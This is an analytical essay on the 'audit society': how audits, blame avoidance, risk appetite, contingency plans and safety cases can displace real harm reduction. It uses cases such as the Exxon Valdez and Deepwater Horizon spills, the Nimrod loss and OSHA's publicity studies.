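Power thought that academics were giving up books for journal articles, while Strathern describes publishers rushing out badly prepared books because scholars needed them for the assessment. They could both be right, since Strathern is mainly describing the humanities and social sciences, but confirming this would require publication counts from before and after the assessment was introduced.

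What counts as colonisation is also partly a matter of judgement. Strathern quotes a magazine for university managers that approved in 1996 of universities adapting their policies to do as well as possible in the assessment. The funding bodies presumably wanted better research, so a department that changed its habits in response may have been doing what they hoped. A critic who calls the change a distortion has to show that the research got worse or that the university lost something more valuable. That requires some way of recognising good research other than the assessors' grades.

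### Why people who dislike audits extend them

Many professionals think that audits damage their work, yet they keep adding to them. Meyer and Rowan would have expected them to keep inspection to a minimum. To explain this, Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, proposes a model of the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider trace a reported result back to its source.

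The audit trail begins with what Power calls primary traces, which are simple, standardised records of events, such as a tick on a checklist or an answer to a questionnaire. Staff then combine these records into an account of the whole organisation's performance, which someone may turn into a score or ranking.

According to Power, people resist making these records because the records seem crude and leave out most of what matters in their job. He calls this "push". But they also feel a "pull", because they enjoy seeing their work confirmed in a figure, and because after a while the figure starts to look like a plain fact. Power calls this appearance "facticity" and stresses that it has little to do with accuracy. Academics know that citation counts are a poor measure of research, for instance, but many still enjoy being cited.

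The model has three stages, and with each one the records do more to shape the work they are supposed to describe. Power illustrates the stages with a story he calls stylised "but not entirely fictional". A chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her work helped him change how he manages his company. She is pleased and thinks no more about it.

In stage one, the university has to start reporting on the impact of its research outside academia. The researcher thinks this is crude, because research benefits society in many indirect ways, including through teaching. But her dean strongly encourages her to write a case study, so she builds one around the email. At this point push is strong and pull is weak. People comply because they must, and some keep the reporting separate from their real work or cheat.

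By stage two, reporting is routine. A newly appointed "chief impact officer" helps the researcher with her case study, which receives the highest score. The dean congratulates her, says he shares her misgivings, and collects a bonus for the university's performance. Colleagues start asking her how to have more impact. She can still criticise the system, but people now mostly want to improve the measures and no longer talk of abolishing them.

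By stage three, she and the colleagues she advises are voluntarily looking for such emails and filing them in case an inspector asks. Power's main claim is that they have acquired a general habit of producing auditable records, as well as the habit of reporting impact. If a government scrapped the impact measure, they would probably build an audit trail for whatever came next.

Power's own career is a real example of the first steps. LSE wrote an impact case study of his research, including his work on the unwanted effects of auditing, for the national research assessment. One effect it lists is that the terms "Audit Society" and "Audit Explosion" have entered policy debate.

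### When the effect is weaker

Staff who produce the records every day get used to them and move through the stages faster than staff who produce them once every few years. Staff who only rarely have to improvise a report may never get past stage one.

How well the records fit the work also matters. A pilot who ticks off a take-off checklist does something useful while leaving a record, and pilots usually help to design the lists, so they have little reason to object. By contrast, when regulators asked banks to demonstrate a good culture, the request had little to do with the staff's existing work. Power expects more resistance in such cases, and more box-ticking, where people create the record without doing what it describes.

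He suggests that people also object less if they spend their free time rating restaurants and comparing schools. People who expect to be blamed will keep more records than they are asked to. The audit trail also spreads faster if powerful specialists promote it. A risk manager whose reports protect the directors from liability has that power, but a diversity officer who runs one half-day course a year and can show only attendance certificates as results probably does not.

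Power finds it hard to imagine an organisation in which all of these conditions are unfavourable. He may be right, but his model is a theory with an illustration, and he presents its predictions as hypotheses for others to test. The closest thing to data in the paper is research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on law schools, whose deans disliked the published rankings but still closely followed the figures behind them.

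Self-interest could explain most of this without any change in what people believe. A law school that falls in the rankings may lose applicants. In Power's story the researcher gets praise, the dean gets a bonus and the impact officer has a job to protect. Studying a university after the rewards had ended could help distinguish between the two explanations. Power's model would look right if staff kept collecting emails that no longer affected anybody's money or reputation, but incentives would be a sufficient explanation if they stopped at once. Power doubts that people ever lose their critical judgement entirely, and lists the assumption that they do among his model's simplifications.

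Software may also change how work is made auditable, because it can record work as it happens, as the forklift logs do in the warehouse example. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) asks whether the audit society thesis needs adjusting now that the boundary between accounting and surveillance is blurring. He had already suggested in 2019 that digital records might make audit trails more important or make the usual summary reports redundant, but he left the question open.

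### Is there an audit society?

Critics have often complained that Power never says what an audit is. Power's 1994 essay opens with a list of audits, from environmental to medical, and Maltby counts nine uses of "audit" or "audits" in eleven lines. The essay says that a definition matters less than how people use the idea. Maltby responds by adding a gym's "training audit" of its customers' muscles and a Scottish school project in which children do a "health audit" of their snacks. If anything called an audit counts as one, the audit explosion could partly be a change in vocabulary.

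For *In Search of the Audit Society*, Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000) interviewed auditors, inspectors and the people they examined in British health care, police forces and schools. They concluded that audit was only one part of a "performance measurement society", which also included more inspection and more self-assessment. They also thought public sector audit was an increasingly questionable activity. In *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, Humphrey and Owen (2000) also dispute how Power defines audit, connects it with performance measurement and explains its causes. They are more hopeful that auditing could do some good.

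The research assessment supports these critics. Its panels judged the quality of academics' publications, which is closer to inspecting the work than to checking a system. If the assessment distorted research, that was probably because money depended on the grades, and more competent auditing would not have helped. Strathern mentions separate "institutional audits", which examined universities' own monitoring procedures and are a much better example of control of control.

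Power (2000) reconsiders his book *The audit society* and accepts that the word "audit" may have become less important since he wrote it, but says that the book's arguments also apply to other forms of monitoring. That may well be right, but it broadens a thesis that his critics already found too vague.

A more serious criticism is that Power chose cases because they fitted his thesis. Maltby cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, which found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. They called the thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", which means picking cases by their outcome. Suppose a hundred hospitals introduce the same audit and it distorts the work in ten of them. A researcher who studies only those ten will find distortion in every case, but won't learn how the audit affected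 the other ninety.

Maltby also quotes Power's 2003 statement that researchers should concentrate on gathering evidence of negative consequences. This is a poor way to find out how common such consequences are. But the study by Hood and colleagues only provides evidence about whether audit grew, and audits could still distort work where their number stayed the same.

Power conceded part of this in his 2000 essay, where he agreed that many of his claims needed more empirical support and that researchers still had to show that the audit explosion was not just a British phenomenon. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) lists three weaknesses that critics had raised: the concentration on Britain, the choice of cases, and the lack of any mechanism to explain why audits persist. He offers the audit trail model as an answer. The model supplies a mechanism, but because he illustrates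 it with a story about a British university, it can't show that audit grew in other countries, or how many organisations went through audits without much harm.

Maltby also argues from history that audit is not always a sign that trust has broken down. In the mid-nineteenth century, shareholders of the cotton companies in Oldham, near Manchester, used amateur auditors from among themselves and relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers printed. These shareholders wanted the information and apparently got it. Maltby ends by questioning the critics' motives, calling the whole literature "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable", in which academics, doctors and civil servants complain that the public no longer simply trusts them.

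The published evidence may be one-sided, because academics wrote most of these criticisms of university audit and students who benefited from it were unlikely to publish articles saying so. But the academics were in the best position to notice what had changed in their work.

By 2019 Power had come to agree in part with the critics who see a use for audit, arguing that accounting can strengthen a value by making it visible. An aim such as sustainability has little influence inside an organisation until somebody turns it into a routine, with records that managers must look at. The routine will simplify the aim and may distort it. Student satisfaction scores, for example, can lead teachers to try to please their pupils, but they also give a school a reason to ask how pupils experience their lessons. Power therefore describes values as "at risk" when organisations measure them, whereas he and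 others had earlier stressed the damage that measurement does.

Power says much the same about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies reacted defensively, documented far more than the law required and turned much of the work into box-checking. Over time, though, the records let people outside the accounts department see and discuss internal control. He gives no figures on whether companies published fewer false accounts as a result.

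## How managing blame displaces managing harm

Companies that documented more than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required were protecting themselves from blame as well as protecting the accuracy of their accounts. If the figures turned out to be false, investors and regulators would want to know what each manager and auditor had done about it. Power uses the term "secondary risk" for the blame, liability or loss of reputation that might face those responsible for managing a primary risk, such as false accounts.

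At Geismar the primary risk was a burst reboiler. The managers who approved the action item also faced a secondary risk, that someone might later ask what they had done about the hazard. The same work often reduces both risks, and a relief valve would have protected the staff as well as the managers. But writing a memo to show that you raised a concern takes time that could be spent checking the valve.

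### Sensible for each person, costly for everyone else

In his 2004 lecture Power argued that professions, companies and governments were putting more and more of their effort into managing secondary risks. He began with his own profession, accounting. Firms had used the term "audit risk" for the danger of approving accounts that were materially wrong, but they extended it to include the danger to themselves from lawsuits and bad publicity. After the collapse of Andersen, Enron's auditor, they also became more careful about which clients to accept. That is prudent for any one firm, but the state gave auditors a monopoly so that somebody would check companies' accounts, including those of companies that look dubious.

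Another example is money laundering. New British rules required accountants and lawyers to report their suspicions to the National Criminal Intelligence Service. An accountant risks very little by filing a needless report but could lose their career by missing a necessary one, so it is safer to report almost anything. The Service's analysts then have to find the serious cases among many more reports.

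Power's last example is the student reference. He says references have become blander, so employers trust them less and pay consultants to investigate applicants instead. A lecturer can't easily fix this alone, because if everyone else writes bland praise, one honest reservation will look damning, and the student may complain.

Power doesn't blame these people, and calls their behaviour "completely rational". But his evidence is thin. The wave of defensive reports was only a press prediction in 2004, and he gives no data on references. The examples make the mechanism believable but don't show how much effort it wastes.

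In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood sorts ways of avoiding blame into three types. Presentational strategies are about what people say and when, such as making excuses or releasing bad news on a busy day. Agency strategies make somebody else responsible, for instance by contracting the work out. Policy strategies are ways of working that leave the least to criticise, such as following a protocol to the letter, refusing to offer a risky service or writing a bland reference. Agency and policy strategies matter more for safety than presentational ones because they change the work before anything has gone wrong. They aren't always harmful, since a contractor may be better at the job and a protocol may be right.

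### A manager with ten hours

A manager could neglect a hazard without any dishonesty, as an invented example shows. The manager has ten hours to divide between reducing the hazard and compiling records to show how careful everyone was. With no work on the hazard, the chance of an accident is 2%, and each hour of work lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. After an accident the manager faces a penalty of 100, some mix of lost pay and disgrace, and each hour spent on records cuts that penalty by 8.

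With x hours on the hazard, the expected penalty (the chance of an accident times the penalty that would follow) is

(0.02 − 0.001x) × (100 − 8 × (10 − x)).

| Hours on the hazard | Hours on records | Chance of an accident | Penalty after an accident | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1% | 92 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5% | 60 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.0% | 20 | 0.40 |

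The manager does best by spending all ten hours on records, which doubles the chance of an accident. If an accident does 1,000 worth of harm to other people, this choice raises their expected loss from 10 to 20 and saves the manager 0.6.

In the second row, moving a single hour from the hazard to records makes the manager slightly worse off, so a manager who starts with every hour on the hazard and adjusts one hour at a time would stay there. But if a new rule requires one hour of records, each further hour of records lowers the expected penalty, because the smaller the penalty for an accident, the less the manager gains by preventing one. Under these numbers, a modest reporting requirement could lead the manager to spend every hour on records.

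The result depends mainly on the assumption that ten hours spent on records cut the penalty by 80%, while ten hours spent on the hazard cut the chance of an accident by only 50%. If each hour on records cut the penalty by 5 instead of 8, spending all ten hours on records would tie with spending them all on the hazard, at 1.0. If it cut the penalty by less than 5, the manager would choose the hazard.

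That figure of 8 depends on what the investigator who sets the penalty examines. Records are valuable to the manager if the investigator reads the file and doesn't look at the equipment, but if the investigator ignores the file, the manager gains nothing from records and has good reason to work on the hazard.

The example also assumes that the manager doesn't personally suffer from the accident. If injury, guilt or some other harm that records can't reduce added more than 60 to the manager's loss, the manager would do better to work on the hazard. It assumes too that records don't make anyone safer, though some, such as a pilot's checklist, do. Finally, it treats the ten hours as fixed, but a company could hire a clerk to keep the records, which would cost money without reducing safety.

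A heavier penalty helps only if paperwork can't reduce it in proportion. If the penalty rose from 100 to 200 and an hour of records still took off 8, the manager would work on the hazard. But if an hour of records now took off 16, the manager would keep writing records.

Power's remedies include workplaces without blame and public acceptance that a reasonable judgement can turn out wrong, although he would still punish "outright rogues". In the example, these remedies could work if they made the penalty small whatever the file contained. The manager would then have no use for extra records and would still have a weak reason to prevent accidents. Power admits his suggestions may seem idealistic, and that it isn't rational for any person or organisation to go first.

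### When regulators protect themselves

Regulators have secondary risks too. *A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks, which threaten members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator. No regulator can prevent every harm, so each societal risk also creates an institutional one. Demands for openness and accountability increase these institutional risks because they expose failures that an agency could once have hidden.

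Regulators respond partly by describing their work in terms of risk. An agency that publishes a ranking of hazards and says it will concentrate on the highest has already explained why it might miss a lower one. Over time, concern for the institution can influence what the agency regulates and how, which Rothstein and his co-authors call colonisation. For example, an inspectorate might visit every school kitchen after one widely reported poisoning, even if takeaways make more people ill. In an accompanying article, *Colonised by Risk*, Rothstein (2006) argues that changes in the problems of regulation explain today's preoccupation with risk better than changes in the problems of society do.

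Power's lecture describes the same habit at the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks and insurers. The Authority supervised firms more lightly if their own controls looked good. Some regulators also began to say openly that things could go wrong and that they couldn't be responsible for every failure. Power saw this as reputation management and doubted that it would work. A regulator might tolerate the near-collapse of Equitable Life, an insurer, as a statistic, but many of its customers experienced it as a catastrophe.

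This account is perhaps too cynical. An agency that can visit only a few of its sites has to choose among them, and publishing the basis for the choice lets people argue with it. The same ranking can reflect the agency's real priorities or be an excuse prepared in advance. To tell which, one would have to compare where the inspectors go with where people get hurt and where a failure would cause the most public outcry. The theory predicts that the potential for outcry will explain some visits that injuries don't. It should apply to any agency exposed to public blame, including a regulator of AI developers.

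### Risk appetite and the financial crisis

Many banks that failed or needed rescuing in the financial crisis had risk departments, limits and reports. Power addressed the crisis five years after the lecture in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), which criticised enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks together under one framework. He wrote that the security this approach gives holds only in some circumstances and may be an illusion.

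In its framework, COSO, the American committee behind the 1992 guide to internal control, asks organisations to keep their risks within their "risk appetite", the amount of risk they are willing to bear. *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), an Eight to Late blog post that quotes Power's essay at length, compares this to a thermostat. Directors set a level, staff monitor the risks, and somebody acts when the risks exceed that level.

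Power objects that an organisation doesn't have a single risk appetite. A bank's sales staff want to take more risk than its auditors do, and each group has reasons. He prefers to treat risk appetite as the outcome of a continuing argument between such groups, covering pay and ethics as well as capital. A single approved number can hide that disagreement. It can also give directors a defence if something goes wrong, because they can show that they set a limit and received regular reports on it.

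Power also thinks the required documentation takes up staff's attention. They work hard to produce evidence that they followed the rules, and stay within what he calls a "cognitively comfortable world" of routine controls. Imagining how the bank might fail is less comfortable and produces less evidence to show an auditor.

The most serious objection is that each organisation assesses its own risks separately, although losses can spread from one to another. Suppose ten banks each decide that they can bear a loss of £50 million, and each holds mortgage bonds that seem unlikely to lose more than that. If one bank has to sell its bonds, the price falls, the other nine make losses and some of them have to sell as well. Every bank's report may have been accurate on the day it was written. According to an LSE blog post, people knew about this danger years before the crisis, but the usual documents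 and calculations represented it in terms of the strength of individual banks.

Power's essay doesn't compare banks, so it can't show that those with a cruder idea of risk appetite lost more. Heavy borrowing and bad mortgages could explain most of the losses. A crude limit is also sometimes better than an argument about how much risk to take. A firm limit on the Singapore trader's positions, properly enforced, might have saved Barings. The idea of risk appetite has survived. In one heading, COSO's *ERM from guidance to action* (2026) offers risk appetite that is "usable (thresholds, triggers, actions)", which suggests that many organisations still have risk appetite statements that nobody can use.

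### Fear of bad publicity as a safety measure

One objection is that fear of blame is often why organisations control harm in the first place. If the manager in the example faced no penalty, they would have no self-interested reason to spend even one hour on the hazard. Power partly accepts this, saying that for a company whose main asset is its name, the distinction between primary and secondary risk may be artificial, and protecting the name is entirely rational.

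OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, and its state counterparts made about 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of the workplaces they regulate, and most fines are small. In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Its director called this "regulation by shaming". According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, he said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations.

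OSHA publicised the worst offenders, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which relies on the cutoff for publicity. A plant fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local paper. For plants on either side of the cutoff, Johnson compared what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 km.

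Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit near plants just above the cutoff. But OSHA's staff didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, which Johnson puts at 1.68 fewer violations, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3. The standard error is 0.64, so the true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.4 violations or large enough to remove nearly all of them. Within 50 km, the estimated fall was 0.66, or about 30%.

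The comparison would fail if managers could arrange to be fined just under the cutoff, but OSHA had not announced the cutoff. In a 2017 draft, Johnson also reports that fines didn't bunch on either side of it, and that there was no effect at made-up cutoffs set at other amounts. Before 2009, a fine above $40,000 made no difference in regions that didn't yet use the rule.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The estimate in an earlier draft was at least 40, but it counted only the effect on workplaces within 5 km, so the larger number probably includes workplaces further away. On either estimate, a press release costs far less than the inspections needed to match it.

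The results suggest that employers did more than tidy up their paperwork. The violations that inspectors rated most likely to cause a severe accident fell by 24% near plants above the cutoff, compared with 17% for all violations (both before adjusting for the loosely followed rule). In the draft, serious accidents also fell. Over three years, groups of workplaces near a plant above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a death or by several workers going to hospital, a drop of 47%.

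The accident result is much weaker than the one on violations. If crossing the cutoff led to a press release only about a quarter of the time, a drop of 0.13 accidents implies that each press release prevented about 0.5 accidents, but the average group had fewer than 0.3. The true effect is probably smaller, and there were too few accidents to estimate it precisely.

Johnson found that within 10 km, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations where unions were common but made no difference where they were rare. Employers in the more unionised places apparently feared that workers would use the news to demand safer conditions. If employers had merely learned that OSHA was strict, violations would probably have fallen in both kinds of place.

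In the ten-hour example, employers couldn't protect themselves with records alone, because an inspector who finds a guardrail missing will cite the employer even if a form records it as present. The study therefore supports the reply to Power only for hazards that a visitor can see. It doesn't show whether a bank's directors, who fear blame for a loss that nobody can observe in advance, will reduce the danger or improve their records.

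Publicity also helps regulators find out where to inspect. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examined 554 OSHA press releases from 2003 to 2023. After a release, tips from workers in the same industry and county rose by about 15%. This amounted to roughly 400 extra tips, which led to an estimated 172 additional inspections. The increase lasted about six months and occurred mainly in states with strong unions, and only when news outlets covered the release.

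Heese and Leonelli also estimate that the press releases prevented 144 injuries, or about one for every four releases. This estimate may be unreliable because their footnote gives the fall in injuries as 0.48%, but their calculation gives 144 only if the fall was 48%.

A regulator can also stop using publicity at any time. In spring 2017 the construction magazine ENR reported that OSHA had announced no enforcement actions against construction companies since the change of president in January. OSHA was publicising violations again by February 2026, when its *News Releases* (2026) included citations after two explosions. But it can only publicise violations that its inspectors find, and it made 20% fewer inspections in 2025, according to figures from six senators in Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026).

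## When plans and safety documents stand in for the ability to act

Unlike a missing guardrail, a company's ability to handle a huge oil spill can't be seen until it has one, so regulators tend to ask for a plan. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called many such plans "fantasy documents". Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, says it is about the often unrealistic planning that organisations do to reassure people that they can deal with emergencies threatening thousands or even millions of lives.

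Clarke argues that problems start when planners have almost no experience of the event they are planning for. They can't copy what worked last time, so they make the plan believable by comparing the event with something familiar. American civil defence planners, for example, treated nuclear war like a larger natural disaster. Such comparisons are often sensible, and a hospital that has practised for a bus crash is probably better prepared for a train crash. But comparisons mislead when the bigger event is a different kind of problem.

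### The plan for Prince William Sound

Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef off southern Alaska and leaked nearly 11 million gallons (about 260,000 barrels) of oil. Clarke, in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, examined the plans for such an accident and interviewed about twenty people from the organisations involved. At least five plans applied. Clarke concentrated on the one by Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil firms, because Alyeska was responsible for the first response.

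Alyeska's plan was 248 pages long, of which perhaps two-thirds was maps and lists of equipment. It included two spill scenarios, which look like this beside the real spill (a boom is a floating barrier, and dispersant is a chemical that breaks oil into fine droplets):

| | 4,000-barrel scenario | 200,000-barrel scenario | Exxon Valdez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 8 knots | 5 knots | Calm at first, about 60 knots by the third day |
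| Boom | Around the ship within 3 hours | At the site within 5 hours | Around the ship after at least 35 hours |
| Dispersant | In use within 9 to 17 hours | No estimate | 4,000 gallons in stock, nearly 500,000 needed |

In effect, Alyeska planned for a catastrophic spill by adding boats to its plan for a manageable one. The large hypothetical spill was fifty times the size of the small one, yet Alyeska assumed the same waves, currents and visibility for both, and slightly less wind for the large one. It also assumed that every agency would know its job and that nobody would misunderstand a message. Judging by the percentages in the plan, Alyeska expected to recover about 63% of the small spill and 65% of the large one.

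On the night of the spill, the barge that was supposed to carry the boom was empty, because Alyeska was about to replace it. Reloading it caused a ten-hour delay. Some people told Clarke that a faster response could have contained the oil while the sea was calm. Clarke grants there is some evidence for this, but thinks the plan would have failed anyway, because the slick was too big for any boom and there was far too little dispersant. The shortage of dispersant is especially hard to excuse, because finding it only required comparing the stock with the amount a 200,000-barrel spill would need.

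Clarke doesn't think greed alone explains why nobody made the comparison. State officials had insisted on the large scenario over Alyeska's objections, but then approved two pages of detail that opened with the company's opinion that such a spill was "highly unlikely". The Coast Guard had reduced its ability to monitor ships in the area. Clarke suspects that twelve years without a catastrophic pipeline spill had made everyone complacent about tankers. Alyeska once had a team that only prepared for and responded to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other main duties, which left the company less able to respond even though regulators still had its plan.

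In the small-spill scenario, Alyeska promised to protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay with boom within six hours. After the real spill, no major organisation did so for several days. Local fishers pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 a BP oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and roughly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. Grist (2010), an environmental magazine, interviewed Clarke three weeks after the blowout and reported that he described most corporate contingency plans as "fantasy documents".

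In June a congressional committee examined the spill plans of five oil companies, including BP, at a hearing summarised in SEJ's *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*. The same small Texas subcontractor had written all five plans. Four, including BP's, discussed protecting walruses, which, as Congressman Edward Markey pointed out, had not lived in the Gulf for three million years. BP's was also one of three that gave a phone number for a marine scientist who had died in 2005.

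The plan's mention of walruses was embarrassing but did no damage. A more serious problem was that BP had told the government it could remove about 490,000 barrels of oil from the water each day. That was more than eight times the 50,000 to 60,000 barrels the well leaked daily, but BP's skimming boats recovered only a small part of the oil. The government had approved the plan, although an official could have learned that the scientist was dead by making one phone call and could have tested the skimmers in a day at sea.

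Clarke studied the Alaskan plan, and Congress examined BP's, because those plans had failed, so neither case shows how many other plans would fail. If most corporate plans are "fantasy documents", as Grist says, the term doesn't help a regulator pick out the dangerous ones. It is more useful to ask what the company has tried in practice. *Contingency Planning*, an article on the early lessons of the Gulf spill, notes that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon held regular fire drills, which probably saved some lives. But BP and the government had apparently never run a full-scale test of their plans for a worst-case spill.

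The drills support the usual defence of planning, that people gain skills and contacts from it even if the plan turns out to be wrong. New York's emergency managers lost their headquarters on 11 September 2001, when 7 World Trade Center collapsed. Nobody had planned for that attack, but the managers had arranged a bioterrorism drill for the following day at a pier on the Hudson. Those preparations helped them get a new operations centre running at the pier within days.

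This defence of planning works only if the people who plan are also the ones who will respond. When a subcontractor in Texas writes the plan, the subcontractor gets the practice instead of the responders. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) are sceptical of planning in general, and count emergency response planning and written safety policies among the safety programmes that yield little.

### How a safety case works, and how the Nimrod's failed

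A spill plan sets out what people will do after an accident, whereas a safety case is supposed to show beforehand, through a structured argument with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases from railways, nuclear plants and oil platforms, and AI developers have recently taken up the idea.

A full safety case can run to thousands of pages, but its basic unit is simple. A small piece of one for an aircraft might look like this:

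- Claim: leaking fuel will not start a fire.
- Argument: fuel needs a hot surface to ignite it, and in every compartment that leaking fuel could reach, either nothing gets hot enough or insulation covers whatever does.
- Evidence: drawings of each compartment, temperature measurements, and reports from engineers who opened the panels and looked.

Setting it out this way lets critics attack each part separately. They may find, for example, that the drawings are out of date or that the argument leaves out a compartment. Engineers also keep a list of hazards, and they should not close one until an argument and evidence deal with it.

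The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft it had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, the kind of danger a safety case is meant to find. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, described this cause in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

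The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the safety case with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the danger of a fire around the hot pipe.

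The Nimrod safety case included the hazard that killed the crew, much as the team at Geismar had written down theirs. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the safety case properly and that they could sign it off. A wing commander in the project team signed it off. According to the London Review of Books, he had not checked it carefully, and the RAF later promoted him. In his review, Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years.

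The review appeared in October 2009 with 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures properly. The following year the ministry set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

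The London Review of Books compares the Nimrod's safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher who caused an outbreak of food poisoning. American meat plants have had to write the same type of plan since the 1990s. The butcher claimed to cool meat faster than is physically possible, and left out the handling of bought-in products, where the outbreak started. Inspectors missed both problems. They would have needed some knowledge of physics to spot the false cooling claim, but they might have noticed the omission by walking round the shop.

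### Tests that can't bring bad news

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, argue that a safety test would often have gone well even if the system were dangerous, though people who rely on the test normally assume otherwise. They use the term "probative blindness" for an activity that gives people much more confidence in safety than its ability to reveal real problems justifies.

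One of their cases is the Boeing 787, whose lithium-ion batteries failed on two aircraft in January 2013. The battery maker had scanned every battery for debris and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either flaw.

Suppose 50 in every 1,000 batteries have a dangerous flaw. A scanner that catches 90% of the flawed batteries and never rejects a sound one removes 45, leaving five among 955, or about one in 190. A scanner that can't detect the flaws leaves 50 in 1,000, but the airline now thinks someone has checked the batteries. The maker could have discovered that the scanner didn't work by putting a few batteries with known flaws in the queue.

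People can also explain away the result of a good test. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check the cement that sealed the well. A rise in pressure would mean the seal was leaking, and the pressure rose repeatedly. The crew decided that fluid outside the pipe must be squeezing it. They repeated the test on a different pipe, got the reading they wanted and accepted it. If they had written down beforehand which readings would count as a failure, they might have found it harder to change the test.

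One of Rae and Alexander's cases is an Australian government programme in 2009 that paid for home insulation. At a meeting in February, industry representatives warned officials about training and the danger of electrocution from foil insulation, which had already killed people in New Zealand. The officials then held risk workshops, hired consultants and produced a risk register. By the time they finished the register in April, it no longer covered worker safety, and they understood the danger less well than before they assessed the risks. Four installers died over the following year, two of them electrocuted while stapling foil.

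Rae and Alexander found these examples by working backwards from four accidents, so they can't estimate how common the problem is. Their definition is also flawed because it requires that the activity changes nobody's beliefs, which can be equally true of a good test of a safe system. A better criterion is whether the result would have been different if the system had been dangerous, and one can often find that out without waiting for an accident.

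### What safety staff do, and what auditors ask for

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) use "safety work" to mean activities whose main purpose is managing safety, such as writing plans and holding risk workshops. The "safety of work" means people not getting hurt. They suggest that because the safety of work is extremely hard to demonstrate, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead.

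This is close to Meyer and Rowan's argument about formal procedures. Like them, Rae and Provan don't dismiss the activity as pointless, because a company that did no safety work couldn't convince anyone that it was doing enough and might have to stop operating. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) describes documents that exist mainly to let work go ahead, such as a safety plan that the client must have before the contract allows anyone to start.

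Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals and found that they concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety and dealing with people. Changing physical conditions was harder for them within the organisation. They often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, so probably no one was checking whether these tasks worked, though they may still have been useful.

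Auditors could correct this by asking for changes to the work itself. But "Audit masquerade", a study by the safety researcher Ben Hutchinson, found only a weak connection between physical safety and the 327 corrective actions it covered, which were changes that companies had to make after an audit. Some of the audits were poorly suited to finding out about daily work and its dangers.

Correcting a document can still matter. At Geismar, adding the standby reboiler's valve to the list of sealed valves might have led someone to seal it. A study of corrective actions also can't show whether injuries fell afterwards. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" to the question of whether audits improve safety.

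Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what auditors could have done differently, and sorted these into nine failures in four groups. In the first group, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. In the second, they saw a known problem getting worse but didn't get anyone to act in time. In the third, people were confused about what the audit was for. The last group includes auditors who concentrated on paperwork, and auditors who missed the danger entirely while praising the company's performance. Hutchinson and his co-authors call this "failing silently".

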